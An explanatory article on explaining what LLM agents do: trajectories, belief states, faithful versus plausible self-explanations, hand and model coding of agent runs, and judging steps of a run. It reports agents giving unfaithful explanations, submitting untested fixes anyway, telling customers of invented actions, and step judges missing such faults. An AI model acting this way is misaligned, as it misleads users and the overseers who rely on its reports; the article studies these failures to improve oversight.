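# Explaining what LLM agents do: action traces, belief trajectories and user understanding

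## What there is to explain in an agent's run

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop: it reads an observation, writes reasoning, takes an action such as a database search or a payment, and reads the result. Companies use such agents to write software, browse the web and answer customers. Explaining an agent means telling a person what it did in a particular run and why. Most earlier work on explaining AI dealt with single predictions, and much of the difficulty of explaining agents comes from how a run differs from a single prediction.

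### The agent loop in five steps

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The practice of alternating written reasoning with actions comes from *ReAct* (2022), which treats each piece of reasoning, or "thought", as a special kind of action. A thought changes nothing outside the model, so it returns no observation. It only adds to the text that the model reads before its next step.

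The run below is invented. A customer bought two kettles from a shop, one arrived cracked, and the shop's agent handles the complaint.

| Step | Observation | Reasoning text | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund | Find the order first | Search for orders under the customer's email address |
| 2 | Two kettles: one for £40, and one for £65 ordered a day later | The customer means the latest order, the £65 kettle | Open the refund policy |
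| 3 | The shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery | Check the delivery date | Open the delivery records |
| 4 | Both parcels arrived six days ago; the courier noted a crushed corner on the £40 parcel | Within 30 days, so a full refund is due | Refund £65 |
| 5 | The payment tool reports success | The request is settled | Tell the customer that the refund for the damaged kettle is on its way |

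The cracked kettle was the £40 one. The agent makes the wrong assumption at step 2. After that, nothing looks wrong, because every tool works and the agent applies the policy correctly, but to the wrong kettle. The courier's note at step 4 points to the right parcel, but the agent takes only the delivery date from that record.

### Trajectory and trace

The full sequence of observations, reasoning text and actions in one run is its trajectory. A trace is the stored or displayed record of a trajectory, and it may be shortened or summarised. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, uses the two words interchangeably for the complete record. The difference matters because many readers never get a complete record. The customer with the kettle sees one message, a support manager might see the column of actions, and a developer might see the whole table.

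Even the developer's copy has gaps, and the worst are in the reasoning column. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of technical documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 they must ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the text of its models' reasoning from developers, although later steps can draw on it. Long runs can lose more detail through compaction, an Anthropic feature that can replace older turns with a summary while keeping recent ones word for word. In a real run, the developer might therefore see the sentence about "the latest order" only in another model's paraphrase, or not at all.

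A trace also differs from the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but as Anthropic points out, what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome is good practice, but it would not have revealed the mistake here. The guide's sample test for a refund agent includes checks that a refund has gone through and is at most 100. The £65 refund would pass both. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare the order list with the courier's note and the payment.

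Other things don't appear in a trace at all, such as what the agent never did (for example, asking the customer which kettle had cracked) and the computation that led it to choose one of the two orders listed. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) say that for robots, transparency mostly concerns what a system does and how, while explainability also covers why. A complete trace shows much of what an agent did and how, but the reader usually has to infer why.

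### Why a run is harder to explain than a prediction

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tasks. For the single prediction, the researchers trained two classifiers to decide whether a job advert was for an IT job. Each decision has one input and one output, so it makes sense to explain it by listing the words that pushed it one way or the other. When the researchers changed the data slightly, the ranking of words stayed nearly the same for the simpler classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) but changed more for the other, a small neural network (0.61).

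They write an agent's run, by contrast, as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action and o the observation that follows. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence. The input to a late step also includes text that the agent itself wrote earlier. A method that scored the inputs to the refund at step 4 might rank the words "£65 kettle" highest, and rightly, yet the developer would still not know how those words got there. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) makes the same objection to current interpretability methods in general: they work on isolated prompts or single steps, so they cannot identify when in a run the reasoning starts to go wrong.

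An error at one step can carry through to the final answer. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding the decisive error in a failed run, includes a case where one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the resulting count as its answer at step 19. Both the method and the benchmark's annotation place the decisive error at step 16. Someone who inspected only the last step would just see a number being passed on. This pattern appears to be common, at least in programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotated set of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

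The same paper argues that identifying the faulty step is not enough to repair a system. A developer also needs to know what carried the error forward, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and what kind of control could have caught it. In the kettle case, the agent's own note about the latest order carried the error forward, and the courier's remark contradicted it. A rule requiring the agent to ask whenever two orders fit the complaint would probably have caught it.

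There is some statistical evidence for slow failures of this sort. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model label 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent for several kinds of fault, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The agent lost track of the state of its task in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74%. This evidence is limited because it comes from one agent on one small benchmark and shows only an association. The percentages also fit 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the paper elsewhere counts 28 and 22. Not every run fails slowly. On a set of web-research tasks, a single wrong choice of tool seemed to be enough to make a run fail, although only two of the 33 attempts succeeded, which left few successes to compare with the failures.

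### Hidden facts and belief states

The kettle run also differs from the job-advert classifier in that the agent can't see which kettle cracked in the customer's kitchen and can only guess from what the shop's systems contain. The standard model of acting with such incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world is in some state, and each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities and brings some reward. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations that depend on it in an uncertain way. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

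*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates belief states with a robot lost in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A belief state is a probability distribution like this one over the facts the agent cannot observe directly, given what it has seen so far. A single best guess would be a poor substitute, because the robot should look for a sign on the wall if it is unsure of its floor but can drive on if it is sure. If the belief state is computed properly, no further detail about earlier actions and observations would improve the estimate of where the robot is now.

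A belief trajectory is the sequence of belief states over the steps of a run. In the kettle example, it might start with a probability of 0.5 for each kettle after the order list. The courier's note should then raise the probability of the £40 kettle to perhaps 0.9 (Bayes' rule determines the size of the change, given how likely such a note is in each case). These numbers are invented, like the run, but they show what went wrong more clearly than the reasoning text does. The agent wrote as if the probability of the £65 kettle were 1 from step 2 onwards, even after the note. When the probability was 0.5, asking the customer would have taken a little time and settled the matter. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, so asking the customer and issuing a refund are compared on the same terms.

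Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) apply this model to language models in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. In each pass through the loop, the agent plans from its belief state and its goal, acts, observes, and updates its memory and belief state. The elements of this description need not correspond to separate parts of the agent. The 1998 robot has a separate component that updates the probabilities, whereas an ordinary LLM agent has only the accumulated text and whatever the language model computes from it. Researchers who want the agent's belief state must either work out what the observations would justify or ask the language model. A probability or description that it gives when asked is called an elicited belief.

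The beliefs an agent states when asked may not match what it does. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' reasons for each move and their beliefs about opponents as they played strategic games with hidden information. It reports systematic mismatches between what the agents say, what they believe and what they do.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Suppose the support manager asks the agent why it refunded £65, and the agent replies that this was the customer's most recent order. An account like this, given in the agent's own words, is a self-explanation. It sounds sensible but may be untrue. The model might have picked whichever order came last in the list. In that case, it would have picked the other kettle if the list had been reversed.

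Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had sometimes conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, while faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output or, for an agent, the action. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination.

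Language models are prone to produce this kind of account. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case in which a model judged whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. Swapping the order of the two answer options reversed the verdict, and the model justified the new one by saying that throw-ins were a job for goalkeepers and defenders. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options. The paper attributes the fluency of such accounts to training on large amounts of human writing and on human feedback, which teach a model to produce reasoning people find coherent. That training does not guarantee that the account matches the actual cause of the answer.

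Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a faithful explanation can still describe a mistake. "I assumed the customer meant the latest order" would be faithful if that assumption did drive the refund, and it is what a developer most needs to know. But readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the tests make different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose assessing how faithful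 an explanation is for particular models and inputs, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful. That seems the right standard for agents too, since their explanations may be more reliable about a tool call than about a hunch.

### What the reader gets

A similar distinction applies to users. Perceived transparency is how well they say they can see and understand what the agent did, while actual understanding is what they can do with the explanation, such as finding an error or predicting the next action. Studies usually measure perceived transparency with rating scales and actual understanding with tasks that have right answers. The two may well differ because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, explanations in ordinary language create a strong impression of transparency whether or not they are faithful.

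Better user performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they learn to rely on the system when the highlights look sensible, but they learn nothing about how it reaches its answers.

Whether that is good enough depends on who is reading. A developer wants to find the step that introduced the error and the change that would prevent it, and a useful but unfaithful signal is a poor guide to these. An overseer, such as an auditor, a regulator or the shop's support manager, wants to know whether the agent followed its rules and stayed within its authority, and whether the record is reliable enough to hold someone accountable. The end user mostly wants to know whether to accept the result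 and, if not, what to contest. The reader's expertise matters too. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, the technical terms in a medical explanation convince a lay reader, but a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

For all three readers, the question is whether an explanation that satisfies them also informs them. The customer with the cracked kettle received a prompt, courteous account of what the agent did, but cannot tell from it that the shop refunded the wrong order.

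## Coding action sequences by hand and with a model

The mistake in the kettle run is easy to find because the run has only five steps. The traces in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Nobody can read hundreds of traces that long and keep in mind how the agents usually behave or where they usually go wrong. Social scientists have a similar problem with interview transcripts. One of their solutions is qualitative coding, in which they attach short labels, or codes, to passages of text, then compare and count the codes. Researchers now code agents' runs this way, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

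### From a run to a list of codes

A coder first splits the run into turns, each usually one pass through the agent loop. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that displays a run this way. The tool styles thoughts, actions and observations differently, and the analyst can switch to the raw text that the model worked from. The analyst can mark a single thought or action as good or bad, but cannot add a comment. The layout suits agents that do one thing after another, and Desmond and colleagues expect branching searches and teams of agents to be harder to display.

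Next, the coder marks each span of text in which the agent does something recognisable and gives it a code from a codebook, which lists codes with definitions and examples. In the second turn of the kettle run, "The customer means the latest order" might get the code "infer a hidden fact", and opening the refund policy might get "retrieve a document".

The codebook often comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers begin without a hypothesis. They assign codes to passages freely (open coding), compare each new passage with earlier ones under the same code, and split, merge or redefine codes as they go. For example, a coder who began with the code "guess" might notice after ten runs that some agents flag their guesses and others treat them as facts, and then split the code in two. Researchers stop at saturation, when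 new data no longer lead to new codes.

### Checking that coders agree

If two people apply the same codebook to the same run and get different codes, the counts depend on who did the counting. The percentage of matching codes is a poor measure of this, because coders who labelled at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the coders agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance if each assigned codes at random but used each code at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

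Suppose two coders label 20 spans as either "reasoning" or "executing" (the numbers are invented):

| | B: reasoning | B: executing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A: executing | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 spans, so p_o = 0.8. By chance, both would choose "reasoning" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "executing" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so p_e = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

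Correcting for chance agreement matters most when reviewers give the same answer almost every time. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in large software systems, two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted about 97% of the diagrams, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance alone.

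A high kappa shows that coders interpreted the codebook the same way. They could still share a mistake, especially if they settled the codebook's definitions together.

### MAST: a codebook for failures

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory to build MAST, a taxonomy of how systems of cooperating LLM agents fail. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, which took each of them more than 20 hours. Three of them then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, average kappa reached 0.88. These coders had just spent about ten hours resolving their differences, so newcomers to the codebook would probably agree less. On two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy, agreement between human coders was 0.79.

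The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes. The percentages below come from 1,642 traces of seven systems. They add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all failures found rather than shares of runs.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying its role (1.5%) |
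| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
| Verification (24%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The kettle run involves only one agent, but a coder could still use the list. "Not asking for clarification" fits the second step. "Incorrect verification" arguably fits the fourth, where the agent checked the delivery date but passed over the courier's note. Two careful coders might well label these steps differently.

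Experts could not label all 1,642 traces, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them using the definitions and some worked examples. On held-out traces, its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, but it missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked. Without the worked examples, kappa fell to 0.58. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, also applies MAST and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label. As is common with failure taxonomies, only failed runs were labelled, so the counts cannot show whether an agent also repeats steps or skips checks when it succeeds.

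Later projects suggest that a kappa of 0.88 is unusually high for such material. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Their agreement on the exact set of categories was 0.57, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders. Agreement was lowest, at 0.37, for repeated or stalled progress, where coders must decide when persistence becomes pointless. All three chose the same faulty step in 74% of cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar difference between types of failure in runs of research agents. Coders could settle a contradiction between a report and its code by checking the files, but they had more trouble with failures that required judging the agent's thinking.

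How to interpret a kappa also depends on whether the annotators were people or models. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for its failure labels as human–LLM agreement, because one of the two reviewers was a language model. As a check, a second person labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output.

### Act-ONOMY: a codebook for behaviour in general

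*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a codebook that covers successful behaviour as well as failures. It has 10 actions, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. For example, the action "executing" includes the sub-action "terminating", which includes the leaf "provide final answer".

Of the ten actions, grounding (exchanges with users, tools, environments or other agents) and retrieval concern the outside world. Reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding and executing cover the work on the task itself. The other three are reflecting (examining the agent's own earlier work), learning (changing how the agent behaves in later tasks) and memory.

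Gao and colleagues drew their codes from research papers, not from agent runs. A language model extracted 780 sentences about agent behaviour from 35 papers. They set aside seven papers for testing and dropped eight as off topic, which left 565 descriptions from 20 papers. They started with six actions from an earlier framework based on cognitive science. The model matched each sentence to a code or proposed a new one, and six authors accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded its suggestions. The list grew to 13 actions, which they merged into ten. The final codebook quotes only 158 descriptions for its 120 leaves, so many leaves have only one example.

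To test for saturation, they had the model code the sentences from the seven reserved papers. No new actions appeared, and the new sub-actions were minor variations on existing ones. They did not expect the leaves to be complete.

Papers tend to describe what an agent is designed to do rather than what it does, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures suggest that this matters, because reflecting makes up 10.8% of 3,455 behaviour descriptions in a wider set of 211 papers, but between 0.8% and 4.7% of the labels on actual runs of three agents. The comparison is rough because the papers and the runs cover different agents.

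A language model applies the codebook to a run in six steps:

1. It divides the run into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action.
2. It picks out the spans of thought and action that show a behaviour.
3. It gives each span an action, a sub-action and a leaf, and proposes a new sub-action or leaf if none fits.
4. For ambiguous spans, it consults a library of difficult cases that people have already decided.
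5. It counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase.
6. It assembles a profile in which the reader can see the quotation behind every label.

Gao and colleagues ran this pipeline on 100 traces from each of three systems: AG2, HyperAgent and SWE-Agent. AG2 is a framework for building teams of agents, and the teams here solved school-level maths problems. HyperAgent, which is a team of agents, and SWE-Agent both try to fix reported software bugs.

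| Share of labels | AG2 | HyperAgent | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 20.3% | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Grounding | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Reflecting | 0.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

Reasoning was the most common action in HyperAgent's runs, at 24.0%, compared with 15.7% in SWE-Agent's. AG2 had the highest proportion of evaluation actions, at 13.6%, perhaps because it was doing maths and its traces contained instructions to verify answers.

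These profiles are stable. Two random sets of 25 runs from the same system had a median distance of 0.06 to 0.07, where 0 means identical profiles, while different systems were 0.15 to 0.24 apart. But the systems had different tasks, and the HyperAgent sample seems to contain only failures, since none of its 100 tasks is on the list of tasks HyperAgent solved. Some of the difference between HyperAgent and SWE-Agent could therefore be due to whether the runs failed or succeeded.

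### How reliable the labels are on real runs

In the paper's main text, agreement between the two human coders is κ = 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, measured on 20 sentences from research papers. These sentences are short, tidy and written to tell a reader what an agent does. Just before a long discussion of the definitions, the same coders had reached only 0.53 and 0.48 on another batch.

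Real runs are harder to code, and the appendices give separate figures for them. The column for models combines two sets of ten runs and covers only spans that all three models marked.

| Level | Two humans (90 quotes) | Human and model (36 quotes, three models) | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65–0.68 |

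Coders agree well on the ten broad actions, but the human coders chose the same sub-action for only 48% of quotes and the same leaf for 30%. The models agree with one another on leaves far more than people do, but they agree with people only about as well as people agree among themselves. The models' consistency therefore gives little reason to trust the leaf labels. The models may interpret quotes in similar ways that the human coders don't share, or they may handle 120 definitions better than people can. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and 36 quotes is a small sample.

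This affects the paper's most interesting finding about a single run. SWE-Agent failed to fix a fault in Django, a web framework. Near the end, it wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run a server, and submitted them anyway. The pipeline marked each of these moves with a separate leaf, and Gao and colleagues describe the sequence as a possible failure pattern, "submit anyway, without verifying". In 32 more SWE-Agent runs, they found an admission of this kind followed by submission in 4 of the 16 failures and 1 of the 16 successes. If the pattern had nothing to do with the outcome, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in three, so it remains uncertain how often such submissions lead to failure. The quotations show that the agent submitted untested work in the Django run, and a reader can check them without trusting any label.

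### Action sequences and success

Counts of codes ignore order, but four fixes in a row mean something different from four fixes with a test after each. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) therefore studied sequences of actions in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They took 40 random runs from each of three software-repair agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands). The runs included about ten successes per agent and 2,822 turns in all. They sorted the actions into eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce the fault, generate a fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They left out the roughly 8% of actions that fitted no category, then counted every sequence of four consecutive actions.

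RepairAgent's successful runs alternated between generating fixes and exploring or explaining, while its failed runs often contained one fix after another. OpenHands's successful runs mixed gathering context, fixing and testing, while its failed runs had long stretches of searching, or cycles of testing and fixing with no other steps in between. Bouzenia and Pradel also list habits that waste effort in any run, such as repeating a search without using the results.

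They then coded how neighbouring parts of a run relate to each other, about 14,000 pairs in total. For a thought and the action after it, the codes were alignment and misalignment. An agent that decides to run the tests relevant to a fault and then runs unrelated ones is misaligned, and may conclude from the passing tests that it has fixed the fault. Misalignment was rare but more common in failed runs:

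| Misaligned thought–action pairs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

In one RepairAgent run, the agent had a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty one. It then continued until turn 38, although the correct patch had been available at turn 6. Among RepairAgent's runs, 12 of 30 failed ones contained a misalignment, compared with 1 of 10 successful ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 turns compared with 22, and so had more chances to contain a misalignment. The paper mentions checks on agreement between coders but gives no kappa.

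Bouzenia and Pradel state that their correlations do not establish causes. Task difficulty could explain them, since a hard fault could lead to both a long, repetitive run and a failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this with 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones. But among agents attempting the same task, those that failed tended to have shorter runs than those that solved it, so length is a poor sign of trouble. This second comparison holds difficulty constant but mixes agents, so longer runs may be typical of more thorough agents.

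Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more effort on validation still succeeded more often on the same tasks. These seemed to be fixed habits of particular agents rather than responses to difficulty. In one example, two agents took 37 and 36 actions on the same fault. One edited the code once, tested it repeatedly and succeeded. The other edited many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

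Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, leave out the reasoning text. They use fixed rules to assign a code to each tool call, which let them process 143,209 runs. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used different models in the same surrounding software and solved nearly the same share of tasks. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or tests. When they compared two halves of one agent's runs, only 6.4% of comparisons showed that much difference. Agents with similar scores can thus work in quite different ways.

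Rules give the same labels every time, but they make mistakes. On 500 actions, they matched the majority label from six language models 82% of the time for the kind of operation and 69% for the kind of edit. No person labelled those actions, so this comparison would not reveal errors the models share.

### What a code leaves open

A code such as "reasoning" describes text that the agent wrote. Act-ONOMY defines reasoning as an internal operation that produces new content, but coders cannot observe that operation. HyperAgent's larger share of reasoning labels may mean that it deliberated more, or only that its agents wrote more to one another. When developers get only a summary of a model's reasoning, coders would be labelling sentences that another model wrote. Gao and colleagues warn that a profile is an interpretation of the recorded runs and that the runs remain the primary evidence.

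In the kettle run, a coder would correctly label "The customer means the latest order" as an inference, whether that thought led the agent to the £65 kettle or the model just took the last order in the list. Coders would agree with each other equally often in both cases. Coding whether the thought matches the action would not separate the two cases either, because a thought can match an action without having produced it.

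Actions have the same problem, because the software around the model also shapes them. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in one setup and 92% in another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that short runs may succeed more often because the software stops the agent early, searches efficiently, or allows few steps. A developer would need to read the source code to know which. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which presents a similar trace-coding tool, also does not explain why any particular run failed.

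Codes can still suggest what to change in a system. Cemri and colleagues noticed that in ChatDev, a simulated software company of LLM agents, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. They gave the chief executive the final say, and task success rose by 9.4%. Separately, adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. The codes helped the researchers decide what to try, but the evidence about causes comes from testing the changes.

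The same approach works on a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave a model the reasoning from a different decision, which usually shifted its preference towards the action that went with that reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) edited only the explicit statements about whether a file was locked, and this changed the agent's move in just one pair of cases. A coder could not have predicted from the original text which sentences mattered. In the kettle example, the developer would have to delete the sentence about the latest order and see which kettle the agent refunds.

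## Finding which steps mattered and why they were taken

A list of coded steps shows the developer what happened in the kettle run, but not which step led to the £65 refund or why the agent took it. Researchers have tried several ways to work out an agent's reasons from such a list.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Labels and outcomes for many runs | Fit a model that predicts success, then score each label's contribution | A ranking of kinds of fault | The labels contain no steps, so the scores cannot point to one |
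| Judging the trace | One full trace and a set of rules | A language model checks the run against the rules | The broken rules, and where the agent broke them | A broken rule may have made no difference |
| Resampling | Everything the agent had read before a step, and a copy of its environment | Redraw the step many times and let the run continue | The change in the chance of success | It shows that a choice mattered, but not why the agent made it |
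| Questions to a simulator | A simulator of the world and the agents in it | A language model proposes changes and reads the results | An explanation in words | The model overlooks causes it does not think of testing |
| Decision path | Many recorded states and actions | Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and put one path into words | A reason for one action | The tree only imitates the agent |

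### Feature attribution and trace diagnosis

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. A common version, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory: it adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent inputs, this reduces to

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the model's weight for input i, xᵢ is the value of that input in the case at hand, and x̄ᵢ is its average value. An input gets a large score if the model weights it heavily and its value is unusual.

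Chaduvula and colleagues, who compared a job-advert classifier with tool-using agents, had GPT-5 read each of the 50 airline runs and mark whether the agent had broken each of six rules, such as keeping track of the task's state or using tools correctly. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from these six yes-or-no values and applied SHAP to the regression, not to the agents' traces themselves. The rules with the highest mean scores were following the user's intent (0.473), tracking state (0.422) and using tools correctly (0.415). No other rule scored above 0.122.

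These averages show the size of an influence but not its direction. The judge flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because successful agents attempted more complex calls and recovered from their mistakes. A developer who used the ranking to decide what to fix would spend time on errors that did little harm. SHAP can also score a single run, and might attribute a predicted failure to poor state tracking, but it could not show where the agent lost track because the six values contain no information about individual steps. It also explains the regression's predictions rather than the agent's choices.

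Trace diagnosis uses the judge's flags directly and links each one to the messages and tool calls behind it, which gives the developer a place to look. In the web-research benchmark, AssistantBench, the judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Other flags were less informative. The judge flagged poor error recovery in 68% of failed airline runs and 68% of successful ones, and it flagged both successful AssistantBench runs for straying from the user's intent.

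The comparison was somewhat unfair to SHAP, which received only the judge's summary of each run, without the information about location. Chaduvula and colleagues also did not test whether correcting a flagged step would have made a failed run succeed. They acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational and leave human checks to future work.

### Judging every step instead of the reply

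Many companies have a language model judge their agents from the customer's request and the final reply alone. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures what such a judge misses, using a simulated support desk much like the kettle shop. A scripted agent handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds the customer or passes the case to a person, and replies. A program then changes one step of a correct run and replays the result. Each faulty run therefore has a known error at a known step, and a "clean parent" that is identical apart from the change and its effects. The test used 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

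Four of the faults do not change the reply. In these, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, requests the policy for a nonexistent product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. In the other two, it stops early or adds an invented promise to its reply.

A mid-sized model, Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of the four hidden faults, which sounds like partial success. But it had received exactly the same text for the clean parents, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

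Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

Δ was zero for all four faults. The judge was reacting to the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case on for reasons such as a non-refundable item. On newer software the same prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of the hidden faults, and Δ was again zero. A better model would not help, because no judge can distinguish two runs from identical text. The kettle agent's reply would likewise have read the same if the agent had refunded the £40 kettle.

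When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Apart from runs that stopped early, it also named the right step for every fault. With only 100 clean runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the model's alarms would be false.

In a further test, the judge saw all the steps but was told to assess only the reply, which separated the effect of what it saw from the effect of its instructions. It still caught every refund that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. Δ across the four hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

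The step judge also had trouble with the agent's reply, where it missed most invented promises. It caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs, but caught the other three wordings in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run it missed, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Testing it only on faulty runs would hide this problem, because it flagged 99% of them.

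Planted faults were also easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 cases. Thirteen runs broke a rule or ended wrongly, all because the agent stopped too soon. The step judge flagged six of these and four of the other 47. In all seven that it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

A step can be accurately flagged without having changed the result. In 125 of the 200 runs with hidden faults, the customer still received the right refund or the case still went to a person. An auditor would want to know about a skipped eligibility check even if it made no difference, but a developer trying to explain a wrong refund needs to know which steps changed the result.

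### Rerunning a step

One way to find out is to return to a step and let the agent choose again. A developer restores everything the model had read up to that point, draws a new step from the same model, lets the run continue to the end, and repeats this many times. The effect of the step the agent actually took is then

effect = P(success | history and actual step) − P(success | history)

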